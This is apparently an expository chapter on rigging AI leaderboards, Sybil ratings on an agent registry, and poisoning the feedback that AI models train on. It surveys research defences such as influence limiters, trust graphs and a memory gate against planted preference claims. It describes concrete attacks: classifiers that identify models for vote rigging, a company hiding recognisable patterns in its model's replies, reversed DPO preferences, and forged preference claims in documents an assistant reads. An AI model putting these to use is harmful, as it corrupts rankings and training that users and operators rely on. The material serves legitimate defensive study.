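Hiding the models' names is supposed to prevent visitors from favouring a particular model. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on which words appear in a reply, and these recognised a chosen model with more than 95% accuracy. They then simulated an attacker who voted only when the target model appeared. Moving the fifth-placed model up one place took 322 votes, and moving it to first took 3,127. The second attack also required 206,000 prompts, because the site picks models more or less at random.

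They estimate the cost of an attack as

cost = classifier + (accounts × price per account) + (actions × price per action)

If the site has no defences, an attacker needs only one account and each action costs almost nothing, so the total is about $440, for the classifier. Limiting each account's activity increases the number of accounts the attacker needs, and requiring a login linked to a phone number or social media profile makes each account more expensive. If the site also rejected repeated prompts, the attacker would need a new classifier, at about $2.20, for every prompt, or roughly $450,000 for 206,000 prompts. A company promoting its own model could avoid this expense by hiding a recognisable pattern in the model's replies.

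The Arena's developers, who worked with the researchers, already had bot protection, rate limits and checks for malicious users, and were adding logins and reCAPTCHA tests. They said at the time that they knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking.

Looking for unusual voting patterns was of limited help because an attacker could escape notice by following the public ranking in every vote that didn't involve the target. The proposed defense was to publish slightly altered scores, so that anyone who copied them would also copy the errors. Larger alterations exposed more attackers but made the ranking less accurate for everyone else.

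Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, showed that an attacker can use nearly every vote to promote a target model, even though that model appears in only about 1% of matches. Chatbot Arena calculates all models' scores together, so a vote against the model ranked just above the target also helps the target. In simulations based on 1.7 million past votes, 20,000 rigged votes raised the target by an average of four places if the attacker voted only in its matches, and by about ten if the attacker voted in all matches. The target still gained five or six places when it appeared in no new matches. Discarding votes that contradicted a model's past record left a gain of at least six places, even at the strictest setting.

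### Changing a ranking with honest votes

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) used more than 100,000 public votes on 55 models to test two attacks that need no dishonest votes.

In one attack, somebody tries to raise a target model's rank by entering extra copies of another model that loses to the target but beats its rival. This works because Bradley-Terry rankings behave like the Borda count, an election method that gives a candidate one point for every candidate a voter ranks below it. Suppose four voters prefer model A to model B and five prefer B to A. B wins by 5 points to 4. Then somebody enters model C. A's supporters rank the three A, C, B, and B's supporters rank them B, A, C. A gets 4 × 2 + 5 × 1 = 13 points and B gets 5 × 2 = 10, so A wins although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. In the experiments, ten copies of a well-chosen model moved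 another model from 19th place to 4th.

The other attack changes the mix of prompts. One model rose from 33rd to 18th place when the researchers added copies of real votes on prompts in Hungarian, its best language. Combining the two attacks raised one model by 45 places.

Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight. To counter copied models, they tried giving less weight to wins by models that rarely win. This cut the largest possible gain from 15 places to 8, but the average possible gain rose slightly, from 2.74 places to 2.81. They ran all these tests offline. The number of votes or prompts an attacker needs grows roughly in proportion to the size of the ranking, so the Arena's main text ranking, with more than five million votes, would be harder to move.

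The Hungarian prompts are a warning for learning agents too. An attacker could train an agent towards one habit by choosing requests for which that habit is right and rating the answers honestly, so every record would be authentic and every rating correct.

### A registry where one rating is enough

Identities cost almost nothing under ERC-8004, the blockchain standard for rating AI agents, and Xiong and colleagues found no evidence of a payment or task behind about 99% or more of its ratings. The standard bars owners from rating their own agents, but it checks only the wallet address, so an owner can get around the rule with a new wallet. The median cost of submitting a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum, 0.42 cents on BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and 0.27 cents on Base.

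Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, and someone wants to raise the average to a threshold τ by adding ratings at the maximum, *M*. The number needed is

*k* = *n*(τ − *m*) / (*M* − τ), rounded up

If the maximum rating is 100 and the threshold is an average of 90, an agent with four ratings that average 88 needs only one more rating of 100, because its ratings fall short by 8 points in total and the new one exceeds the threshold by 10. An agent with 1,000 ratings that average 80 would need another 1,000 ratings of 100 to reach the threshold. Most agents have few ratings, and on each blockchain a single top rating was enough to lift the median agent past 90, counting only ratings that appear to use a scale of 0 to 100. On Base, the median agent with traceable payments had received $0.70, about 259 times the cost of the rating.

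This calculation assumes a maximum rating of 100, but the registry doesn't enforce that limit and accepts numbers of up to 38 digits. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would reduce its average to zero.

Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybil identities by tracing each reviewer's wallet back to the wallet that first sent it money. Common funding linked 90.6% of reviewers to suspected groups on Base, 73.5% on Ethereum and 59.2% on BSC. Shared funding doesn't prove fraud, since a currency exchange may also be the first to fund many unrelated customers. But some of the behaviour is hard to explain innocently. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave ten scores of 100 to ten agents, and 79 of the wallets were never active again.

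Removing the suspected ratings leaves 15.8% of the rated agents on Ethereum, 77.9% on BSC and 86.8% on Base with no ratings. Among agents that still have some, the suspected ratings had raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9.1 points on BSC. On Base, the method flagged 92.6% of the records with a claimed proof of payment, the same share as among records with no evidence. The registry doesn't check the claim, so anyone can make it.

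### Using fake users to sabotage a rival's model

The studies so far concern rankings and recommendations, but Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, studied an attack on what a model learns. They consider an image service that shows users several pictures and trains its next model on the ones users choose. A competitor knows what people like because it serves a similar public, and it hires users to choose the pictures people like less on the rival service.

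If users choose from many pictures at a time and training works perfectly, the share of each kind of picture changes as follows:

next share = current share × [(1 − φ) × *g* / average *g* + φ × *h* / average *h*]

Here φ is the proportion of hostile users, *g* is how strongly genuine users favour that kind of picture, and *h* is how strongly hostile users favour it. Suppose the model produces equal numbers of landscapes and portraits. Genuine users favour landscapes by 3 to 1, and hostile users favour portraits by the same margin. Without hostile users, the next model produces 75% landscapes. If 20% of users are hostile, it produces 65%. When the process repeats, the share of landscapes still eventually approaches 100% with 20% hostile users, but it never exceeds 70% with 40% hostile users.

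Wei and Zhang prove that the model keeps improving for genuine users if the two groups' preferences are positively correlated. If the correlation is negative, the model can still improve, as it does in the example with 20%, but improvement isn't guaranteed.

A competitor can do more damage by choosing which judgements to falsify. In experiments with small image models, the researchers ranked ten kinds of object by preference, with aeroplanes first, and reversed 20% of the comparisons between pictures. When they picked the comparisons at random, the model still produced a fair number of the favourites. When an algorithm picked the most damaging ones, users' average satisfaction fell over ten rounds of training, and the model came to produce mostly the kinds of object users liked least. Image quality didn't noticeably decline, so a check for blurred or distorted pictures would have missed the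 attack.

Adding real photographs pulled the model towards the mix of objects in those photographs, but not towards what users preferred. Removing unusual choices could also remove minorities' genuine preferences, and the algorithm was designed to keep its changes inconspicuous. The users were simulated, and nobody has shown that a company has done this to a competitor. Still, the experiment uses the same kind of cycle as an agent that trains on its own rated answers.

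### What each remedy makes expensive

None of the common remedies makes fake feedback impossible. Each increases the cost of a different part of the attack.

| Remedy | What becomes expensive | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Verified purchase or use | Rating something without being a customer | Refunding real customers for their purchases |
| Deposit | Getting caught | Fakes that nobody detects |
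| Account age | Starting again under a new name | Preparing accounts in advance or buying old ones |
| Proof of personhood | Posing as several people | Hiring people or renting their identities |
| Legal penalties | Faking by businesses that a court can reach | Faking by anonymous or foreign attackers |

Requiring a verified purchase before a review costs an attacker most when the product is expensive. Paying for a hotel night is a real obstacle to faking a review, but anyone can talk to a free agent without spending money, so proof of use alone does little to protect a free service.

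Xiong and colleagues recommend that feedback cost more the more influence it has, for instance by requiring a deposit that the rater forfeits after a successful dispute. How well a deposit deters fake ratings depends on how accurately the shop detects them. If a shop takes a $10 deposit and catches one fake in ten, each fake costs the attacker $1 on average. If it also wrongly takes the deposit of one honest rater in a hundred, each honest rater loses 10 cents on average, and some customers will decide not to rate. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) instead limits the money that honest customers can lose to fake agents, however many identities an attacker creates.

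Proof of personhood aims to give each person one identity without necessarily revealing who they are. Ford and Strauss (2008) proposed "pseudonym parties", gatherings at which each person who attends receives one online identity. If the parties are all held at the same time, nobody can attend two. This meets the conditions that Douceur thought unrealistic for computers, because everyone takes the test at once and each person has exactly one body. Newer systems such as World scan people's irises instead, which is more convenient but requires trust in whoever runs the scanners. Neither approach can stop people from letting an attacker use their identity, so the price of a fake rater depends on what they charge, which may not be much.

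In the United States, a Federal Trade Commission rule in force since October 2024 prohibits businesses from creating, buying or selling reviews by people who don't exist or haven't used the product. It covers reviews written by AI and also bans paying for reviews on the condition that they are positive or negative. A business that knowingly breaks the rule can face a penalty of more than $50,000 per violation. However, the rule defines a consumer review as one published on a site or platform for displaying such reviews. A private thumbs-down that only trains an agent would apparently fall outside this definition, though laws on fraud or unfair competition might still apply.

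### What remains after the fake accounts are gone

A site can correct a biased ranking if it keeps the individual ratings. When the camping shop deletes the two fake accounts, its prediction for Anna returns to exactly 2.0, although customers who bought the tent in the meantime have still lost money.

An agent that has trained on fake ratings doesn't recover when the operator deletes them. If the operator takes 100 days to find the fakes, as Amazon typically did, and trains a new model every five hours, as Cursor has done, it will have trained about 480 versions by then, each building on the one before. The operator could go back to the last version from before the attack, but it would lose what honest users had taught the agent since, unless it had kept their feedback and could repeat the training. Similarly, harmful written skills can outlast the records from which an agent learned them.

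In Wei and Zhang's model, the attack also affects what honest users can teach afterwards, because they can choose only from what the model shows them. Suppose the hostile users reduce landscapes to 1% of the pictures and then leave. If honest users favour landscapes by 3 to 1, the ratio of landscapes to portraits triples each round, and landscapes regain a majority after five rounds. If the model has stopped producing landscapes altogether, honest choices cannot bring them back, and the operator has to restore them from an older model or outside data.

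## Limiting how far any rater can move the agent

Some fake accounts will get past any check, and some hostile raters are real people with one account each. An operator can still combine feedback in a way that limits hostile raters' influence, even if nobody can tell who they are.

### Mean, trimmed mean and median

Suppose ten honest customers of the camping shop rate one of the agent's replies from 0 to 10. Their ratings are 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5, so the reply deserves about a 3. A competitor then adds ratings of 10. The shop could combine the ratings using the mean, the median (the middle rating) or a trimmed mean, which here drops the highest and lowest fifths and averages the rest.

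| Fake ratings of 10 | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 4.2 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 6.3 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| 11 | 6.7 | 7.1 | 10.0 |

A single fake rating moves the mean. The trimmed mean holds up while all the fakes fall within the top fifth of ratings, which it drops. Beyond that, it keeps some fakes and still drops honest low ratings, so with nine fakes it is further from 3 than the mean is. The median stays within the range of the honest ratings until fakes make up half of the total, then abruptly leaves that range.

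The median is robust because it ignores most of the information in the ratings. With thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, it is a majority vote, so a reply that 49% of customers disliked scores the same as one that everybody liked. All three methods also treat a first-time rater like one with a long record of good judgement.

### Earning influence by being right

The influence limiter, which Resnick and Sami published in 2007, uses that record. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describe a system that makes predictions for one person, such as the probability that Anna will like a product. Each account that rates products has a reputation *R*, which starts very low. When the account rates something, the limiter works out where the prediction would go if it took the rating at full value, and moves only part of the way:

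new prediction = (1 − β) × old prediction + β × full-value prediction

where β is *R* or 1, whichever is smaller. Once Anna has rated the product herself, the account's reputation changes:

new *R* = *R* + β × (error of the old prediction − error of the full-value prediction)

The error can be the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if Anna likes the product and 0 if she doesn't. Suppose the old prediction was 0.5 and a new account's rating would have moved it to 1. If Anna likes the product, the error would have fallen from 0.25 to 0, so the account's reputation grows by a quarter. If she dislikes it, the error would have risen from 0.25 to 1, so the account loses three quarters of its reputation. An account that repeats earlier ratings gains little reputation because those ratings have already moved the prediction.

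The damage bound follows from these rules. An account never risks more than its reputation on one product, so *R* can't fall below zero. Each gain in reputation reflects an improvement in the predictions at least as large. The harm an account does can therefore exceed the good it has done by at most its starting reputation. If every account starts at *c*/*n*, an attacker with *n* accounts can do at most *c* in net damage across all products.

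This protection also slows honest newcomers in gaining influence. To limit 1,000 fake accounts to a total damage of 1, each account must start with an influence of 0.001. In situations like the one above, an honest rater who is always right must then rate 31 products to reach full influence. If the limit must hold against a million fake accounts, that rater must rate 62. The amount of information the limiter discards from each honest rater grows with log(*n*/*c*).

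Resnick and Sami proved that any method with the same guarantee must discard about that much in the worst case, because telling an informed rater from a random guesser takes many ratings. A recommender that could withstand an unlimited number of fake raters would therefore have to ignore everyone, which would make it useless.

The bound limits an attacker's net damage, not the damage to any one product, so an attacker could rate hundreds of stoves honestly and then use the accumulated influence on a single tent. The bound also counts only a rating's immediate effect on a prediction, although a false rating may distort later predictions too. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* (Christiano, 2014) describes a protocol for people deciding whether to deal with one another, which likewise limits the damage from each malicious user.

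### Trust that flows through a graph

A shop can also let accounts it already trusts vouch for others. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that such a system can't treat all accounts alike. It needs a starting point that nobody can copy, because if reputation depends only on who trusts whom, an attacker can copy the whole honest network with fake accounts, and each fake account will have the same reputation as the account it copies.

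EigenTrust starts from a few accounts chosen in advance. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, designed it for people who download files from each other's computers. Each account *i* divides one unit of trust among the others in proportion to its good experiences minus its bad ones, ignoring negative totals. Let *c*ᵢⱼ be the share that goes to account *j*. The system then repeats this calculation until the numbers settle:

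new trust in *j* = (1 − *a*) × (sum over all *i* of *c*ᵢⱼ × trust in *i*) + *a* × *p*ⱼ

Here *p*ⱼ divides one unit among the accounts chosen in advance and is zero for everyone else.

Suppose a staff account gives all its trust to an honest customer. The customer gives 90% of hers to the staff account and 10% to a fake account that has fooled her, which belongs to a group of fakes that trust only each other. If *a* is 0, trust flows into the group but never out, and the group eventually holds all of it. If *a* is 0.2, the staff account ends up with 47% of the trust, the customer with 38% and the fakes with 15%. Adding more fakes would only divide the 15% among more accounts. The group's total is (1 − *a*)/*a* times the trust that honest accounts give it. Here that multiple is four, so small mistakes by honest accounts still matter.

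In simulations, EigenTrust substantially reduced downloads of fake files even when 70% of the participants worked together against it. It assumes that people who supply good files also give honest ratings, and that none of the accounts chosen in advance as trusted belong to the attacker.

SybilGuard and its successor SybilLimit use friendships instead. In *SybilLimit*, Yu, Gibbons and colleagues assume that an attacker can create any number of accounts and link them to each other, but can make only a few links to honest people. In SybilGuard, each account starts a random route from friend to friend, and an existing member accepts a newcomer if their routes meet. Two routes that cross the same link in the same direction stay together afterward. Routes from fake accounts can enter the honest region only through those few links, where they merge, so the number of fakes accepted depends on the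 number of links and the length of the routes. In a simulated network of a million honest accounts, SybilGuard accepted about 2,000 fakes per link and SybilLimit about 10.

*Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (Yang, Wilson and colleagues, 2011) studied about 660,000 fake accounts on Renren, then the largest social network in China, and found that they did not fit the assumption. More than 70% had no link to another fake. The largest connected group had about 135,000 links among its members and 9.8 million to real users, who had accepted friend requests from strangers with attractive photographs. Simple limits on behaviour worked better. A detector that used how often an account sent requests, how many people accepted them and whether its friends knew each other caught 98.7% of 1,000 known fakes and wrongly flagged 0.5% of 1,000 real accounts.

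The methods also assume that a random route quickly reaches every part of the honest network. *SoK*, a survey of these defences by Alvisi, Clement and colleagues, reports that real networks consist of close communities with relatively few links between them. An honest group of climbers who know only each other could therefore look much like a group of fakes. The survey recommends the more modest aim of giving each member a list of the accounts that are most trustworthy from that member's own position.

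### How AgentValve limits payments

AgentValve applies the idea to money. Each link from one agent to another has a capacity in dollars, and a payment goes through only if a chain of links from buyer to seller has enough unused capacity. If honest agents have two links to a fraudulent group, each worth $10, they can have at most $20 at risk at any moment, whatever the group's members claim about each other. When Zhang and colleagues added up to 10,000 fake identities to such a group, AgentValve's limit stayed the same, while two systems based on global scores would have authorised 10,000 times as much.

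A payment reserves capacity along its route, and the buyer's feedback determines what happens to that capacity. If the buyer is satisfied, the capacity becomes free again and the buyer gains a direct link to the seller, worth the amount paid. If the buyer complains, the reserved capacity disappears. A hostile buyer could use false complaints to destroy honest agents' capacity, so AgentValve limits each route to *H* links. The capacity they lose is then at most *H* − 1 times what the attacker has paid them.

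The $20 limits the amount at risk at any one time, not the total loss over time. A fraudulent seller can gain more capacity from satisfied buyers. If a cheated buyer doesn't complain before the deadline, the seller can also reuse the capacity for another fraud.

Some payments by honest agents also fail. In a network built from real Ethereum transactions, 44% of test payments were impossible because the links lacked capacity, and AgentValve admitted only 50% even with its loosest limits on routes. Zhang and colleagues mention that an earlier system, SumUp, limited votes in a similar way, so the approach could also apply to ratings.

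### Paying raters to agree honestly

The influence limiter needs an outcome to check ratings against. Peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) proposed, compares each rater's report with another rater's instead. The system treats the first report as a forecast of the second and rewards the rater according to how accurate that forecast is.

Suppose half of the agent's replies are good, and a customer has a good experience with 80% of good replies and 20% of bad ones. A customer who had a good experience should then expect a 68% chance that the next customer will report one, and a customer who had a bad experience should expect a 32% chance. The shop treats a thumbs-up as a forecast of 0.68 that the next customer will report a good experience and a thumbs-down as a forecast of 0.32, and pays the customer $1 minus the squared error. If everyone else is honest, a satisfied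 customer earns 78 cents on average for a thumbs-up and 65 cents for a thumbs-down. A dissatisfied customer also earns more by being honest, so honesty is an equilibrium.

Always pressing thumbs-up is also an equilibrium. If everyone else does it, a customer earns 90 cents for doing the same and 54 cents for a thumbs-down, whatever the reply was like. The ratings then carry no information, and everyone earns more than if everyone rated honestly. One person with many accounts could easily arrange this. Peer prediction also requires the shop to know the probabilities in advance, and it assumes that raters want the money more than they want to mislead the agent.

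### Limits inside the training step

A learning system can limit influence while it computes an update. A per-user cap allows each account only a fixed amount of weight. Gradient clipping limits the strength of each contribution. A gradient lists the changes to the weights that a piece of feedback calls for, and clipping shrinks it if its overall length exceeds a set maximum, *L*. If training averages one clipped gradient from each of *N* accounts, *k* hostile accounts can contribute at most

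*k* × *L* / *N*

to the update. Ten accounts out of 1,000 can contribute 1% of *L*. However, this is a limit per update. If the ten always push in the same direction and nobody pushes back, they can move the model by the full length *L* in 100 updates. The cap also assumes one account per person.

DPO, the method that learns from pairs of answers, has a similar limit built in under some conditions. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, studied an attacker who reverses some of the preferences in a fixed dataset. In their model, the probability of an answer depends on a weighted sum of fixed features. Reversing one preference then changes the gradient by the same amount at every stage of training, and by no more than 2β, where β is a setting of DPO. An attacker with an exact target model in mind must therefore reverse at least

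|*g*| / 2β

preferences, where |*g*| is the strength with which the original data would pull the model back from the target. If |*g*| is 20 and β is 0.1, that means at least 100. This is a minimum and doesn't guarantee that 100 would be enough. In a real language model, the effect of a reversed preference changes as the model learns.

Corruption-robust methods assume a limit on how much feedback an attacker can change. A bandit algorithm repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the reward for each choice. Corruption-robust versions typically guarantee that the reward lost to an attack is at most some multiple of the total change the attacker makes to the rewards. This guarantee is useful against a short attack, but it weakens if the attack continues as long as the agent learns, because the total keeps growing. In preference learning, methods usually assume that the attacker has altered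 at most a certain fraction of the comparisons. An operator who doesn't know the real fraction can't tell whether the guarantee applies.

### When reward poisoning is cheap

The structure of a problem sometimes protects an ordinary learner from attack. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies linear Markov decision processes, in which an agent acts step by step and both its rewards and its next situation depend linearly on known features. The attacker sees everything, can change any reward and wants the agent to behave in a particular way. An attack counts as efficient if the total tampering it requires grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

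They proved that a cheap attack exists exactly when there is a set of false rewards that meets three conditions:

- The attacker's chosen behaviour is better than every alternative by some positive margin, in every situation that the behaviour leads to.
- The rewards for the chosen behaviour itself stay the same.
- The false rewards fit the linear model and its limits on size.

The second condition limits how much feedback the attacker has to alter. They need to alter it only when the agent tries an action other than the one they want, and a good learner does that less and less often.

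Suppose the camping shop's agent can give a short answer, which earns a reward of 0.4, or one twice as long, which earns 0.8. The attacker wants short answers. If the agent learns about the two separately, the attacker can report 0.2 for long answers until the agent rarely tries them. But if the agent assumes that reward is proportional to length, the genuine 0.4 for a short answer implies 0.8 for a long one. Under that assumption, the attacker can't make long answers look worse while leaving the reward for short ones genuine, so the total amount of falsification would have to grow in proportion to the number of rounds.

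This protection depends on an assumption that could be wrong, since customers may not like an answer twice as much when it is twice as long. An attacker who cannot make the agent behave exactly as they want may also succeed by accepting a slightly different behaviour. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested their condition on more complex learning tasks by first approximating the tasks with linear models. The condition distinguished the tasks that were easy to poison from those that were hard, but the proof covers only the approximations.

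### Raters who exaggerate

Other raters may want only to get their own way. When a student and a teacher train the same assistant, each has a reason to exaggerate their preferences. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) call a learning method strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others do.

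They show that one existing method is far from strategyproof. In the worst case, a single person can make its result almost arbitrarily bad for the group by exaggerating a preference about something that nobody, including that person, cares about. But fully strategyproof methods can also serve the group poorly. With *k* raters, any such method achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible average satisfaction in the worst case. The proof uses a classic theorem about voting, which implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow one particular person or always choose between the same two options.

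Their own method leaves people a small incentive to lie. It uses each person's comparisons to estimate how much they value each feature of an answer, takes the median across people for each feature, and chooses the behaviour that does best under cautious estimates based on those medians. The most a person can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of comparisons each person makes, so halving that gain takes about four times as many comparisons.

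The guarantee holds only if preferences depend linearly on known features, each person's comparisons cover the possible behaviours well, and the agent can adjust every feature independently, for example by giving more detail without becoming less friendly. It also takes the group of raters as given, so somebody who controls more than half of the accounts controls every median.

### A rare subject and a correct minority

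Suppose the shop's agent wrongly tells a customer that an unusual stove fuel is safe to burn inside a tent. In one case, five coordinated accounts approve the answer and nobody else rates it. In the other, 38 honest customers approve it and two stove engineers object.

| Method | Five fakes, no honest ratings | Two engineers against 38 customers |
|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean or median | The fakes decide the result | The engineers have no effect |
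| Influence limiter | New accounts have little effect, but accounts with a good record have a lot | The engineers gain influence if their earlier ratings proved right |
| Trust through a graph | The limit holds if the fakes have few links to honest accounts | The engineers count for more if trusted accounts vouch for them |
| Peer prediction | The fakes agree with each other and earn the most | The engineers earn more by approving |
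| Clipped gradients | The limit holds for each update, but the updates add up | Clipping may weaken the engineers' correction |
| Strategyproof median | No guarantee, because most raters have said nothing about the fuel | The engineers have almost no effect |

The first case is difficult because most of these methods rely on honest ratings to oppose the false ones. Under the bound for DPO, for example, a comparison that the attacker adds can pull on the model with a strength of at most 2β, the same limit as for a reversed one. If no honest comparison involves the fuel, only DPO's penalty for moving away from the original model resists the change, so |*g*| doesn't grow with the amount of honest data. This fits Hillel and colleagues' explanation of why the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share. Yang, Xu and Lai cite an analysis in which the number had to grow in proportion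 to the dataset, but that result is about misleading the model in general, not about one isolated subject.

The influence limiter has a gap here too, because it reduces an account's influence for a false rating only after a later rating reveals the error. If nobody ever honestly rates answers about the fuel, an account with a good record on tents can repeat the false claim without losing any influence.

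Weighting the ratings by trust doesn't help if the shop then takes an average, because accounts that hold 1% of the trust in the whole system may hold all of it among the people who rated this answer. The shop could instead require a minimum total trust before it changes anything. It could also count its existing judgement of the answer as, say, 20 ratings. If that judgement is a 3 out of 10, five fake ratings of 10 would raise the average only to 4.4, but fifty would still raise it to 8. Both rules slow down honest corrections on rare subjects, where one customer may be the only person to notice a mistake.

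The engineers have the opposite problem, because most of the methods treat disagreement with the majority as a sign of error. Under the peer prediction payments described above, an engineer who expects 90% of customers to approve would earn 86 cents for approving and 57 cents for objecting. The influence limiter can reward a correct minority, but the engineers might need dozens of checked ratings to gain full influence, which could be slow because few people ask about this fuel. Rating tents would build a record faster, but those ratings are weak evidence of who understands stoves.

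The shop could instead verify the engineers' qualifications and give them more say on questions about fuel. It would then have to decide in advance whose expertise counts, and an engineer who works for the fuel's manufacturer might qualify too.

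## Deciding which feedback becomes a lasting change

An operator that has identified its raters and limited their influence still has to decide what each piece of feedback may change. This happens at promotion, and the choice there is wider than yes or no. The camping shop could give its gate five outcomes:

| Feedback | Outcome | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A logged-in customer writes that she prefers short answers | Accept | The agent saves the preference in her memory |
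| She asks for short answers while comparing stoves | Narrow | The preference applies only to product comparisons |
| She pastes a post that recommends one seller to people like her | Quarantine | The shop stores the claim where the agent can't use it until other evidence supports it |
| A message contradicts a preference she has held for a year | Ask | The agent asks whether she has changed her mind |
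| A seller's page thanks the agent for choosing its tent | Reject | Nothing changes |

None of these outcomes affects another customer. The customer is the authority on her own preferences, so the gate only has to establish that she expressed this one and meant it. Her complaint that members get 60 days to return a tent is different, because accepting it would change the answer every member gets. She doesn't set the returns policy, so the shop has to confirm the claim with the returns team instead of with her. A gate should therefore determine how many people a change would affect before checking whether the feedback is genuine.

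### What timing and channel can't settle

*CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) presents a gate for a personal assistant's memory. In its example, a user likes detailed technical explanations, but in the sixth week a sentence appears saying the user now wants short summaries without code. The user may have moved into management, may want brevity only in meetings, or may be making a sarcastic remark about a long answer. An attacker may also have planted the sentence in a document the assistant read.

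Many systems decide such cases from two facts: how long ago anything last supported the old preference, and the channel through which the new claim arrived. Hossain and colleagues prove a limit for every rule that uses only these facts:

share of forged claims accepted + share of genuine updates rejected ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ is the total variation distance between genuine and forged claims, which measures how distinguishable they are. It is 0 if both have the same mix of timings and channels, and 1 if they never overlap. The limit applies to the attacker who imitates genuine updates most closely.

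The share of genuine updates that any rule accepts can exceed the share of forgeries it accepts by at most δ. If δ is 0.4 and a rule accepts 10% of forgeries, it can accept at most 50% of genuine updates.

Suppose that half of genuine updates arrive in the user's chat messages and half in documents or tool results. Attackers get 10% of their forgeries into the chat, for instance by writing something that users will paste, and genuine and forged updates have the same timing. Then δ is 0.4, and a rule that trusts only the chat accepts 10% of forgeries and rejects half of the genuine updates. If attackers get 30% of their forgeries into the chat, δ falls to 0.2, and the same rule accepts three times as many forgeries while still rejecting half of the genuine updates.

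Hossain and colleagues checked the limit on 480 pairs of genuine and forged claims, matched by subject and position in the conversation. For the one attacker they simulated, the estimated distance was 0.335, so the two error rates of any rule limited to timing and channel had to add up to at least 0.665 on this sample. A filter that accepted only the user's channel reached this minimum, allowing for rounding, by letting through 20.8% of the forgeries and rejecting 45.6% of the genuine updates.

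A rule that uses the user's whole history can do better, because the history may show, for example, that the user has switched between the same two preferences before. A separate classifier trained on full histories showed that the distance was at least 0.61, which lowers the minimum total error against this attacker to 0.39 or less.

### Why a question escapes the limit

The limit applies to rules that use only the evidence already available. Asking the user a question adds evidence that the attacker didn't write, and the proof assumes that the attacker can't tamper with the answer.

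Suppose the answer is wrong with probability ε, and the interruption costs as much as a probability κ of making a mistake. The agent should then ask whenever its best guess has a greater chance of being wrong than

κ + ε

In the simulated conversations, 8% of answers were wrong, and Hossain and colleagues estimated the loss of user satisfaction from the delay at 0.094. These add up to 0.174, so the agent should ask if its best guess has a 30% chance of being wrong but not if the chance is 10%. This is only a rough guide, because they did not show that a loss of satisfaction is comparable to a probability of error. They also concede that much of the result follows from assuming that the answers are accurate.

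The assumption can fail in a real product, where a browser agent could answer the question itself or a tired user could approve it without reading. The question therefore has to go through a channel the agent can't reach, and users have to be asked sparingly. CAPTURE's budget allows one question in every twelve interactions.

### How CAPTURE handles a claim

CAPTURE processes each message, document or tool result as follows:

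1. A small language model extracts any claim about the user's preferences. It records whether the claim is general or limited to one subject, whether it sounds permanent, and where it came from. About seven in ten items contain no such claim.
2. The gate, a trained neural network, combines the claim with its running picture of the user. It takes account of the time between events, so a remark made nine days ago counts for less than one made this afternoon.
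3. The gate gives a probability to each of six actions: keep the old preference, add a new one, narrow the old one, replace it, quarantine the claim or ask the user.
4. If the probabilities are too evenly spread, the agent asks. The threshold corresponds roughly to being undecided among three or four equally likely actions.

The memory has three layers, which hold lasting preferences, preferences tied to one subject, and passing wishes. Before a learned adjustment is applied, confidence halves in about 69 days in the first layer, about seven days in the second, and less than a day and a half in the third. To overwrite a lasting preference, the user must express the new one in two separate sessions or three times in one session, and the gate's confidence must be high each time.

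CAPTURE stores a quarantined claim, but the agent can't retrieve the claim when writing a reply. The claim's weight after *t* days is *e*^(−0.135*t*), which falls to 0.15 after 14 days. CAPTURE then moves the claim to a log that the agent can't search, and only an explicit correction by the user can bring it back. If matching evidence arrives within the 14 days, the claim moves into normal memory. Other quarantined claims don't count as evidence, so two planted claims can't corroborate each other while both are in quarantine. In 58% of the attacks that CAPTURE blocked, the claim was quarantined and no matching evidence followed.

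### What the gate achieved

The main test used 480 simulated histories from 96 users. An attack counted as successful only if the planted claim entered usable memory and then changed a reply. Some histories also contained jokes, typing errors and weak hints that should not have changed anything.

| Method | Successful attacks | Genuine updates followed | Jokes and errors saved as updates | Successful attacks by an adaptive attacker |
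|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer whatever is recent | 51.6% | 85.7% | 41.2% | Not tested |
| Replace any contradicted preference | 34.8% | 81.5% | 24.1% | 37.2% |
| Accept only the user's channel | 20.0% | 74.1% | 19.6% | 22.1% |
| Simpler network, same training labels | 15.9% | 82.1% | 12.4% | 27.9% |
| CAPTURE | 11.5% | 83.5% | 8.9% | 24.7% |

(These percentages come from different sets of histories for attacks and for genuine updates, so adding them together wouldn't test the limit above.)

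The agent in the third row, which learns only from its user's own channel, failed to follow 25.9% of genuine updates, compared with 14.3% for the method that prefers recent information. People state most of their preferences themselves, so an agent that learns mainly from tool results would probably miss more updates under the same restriction.

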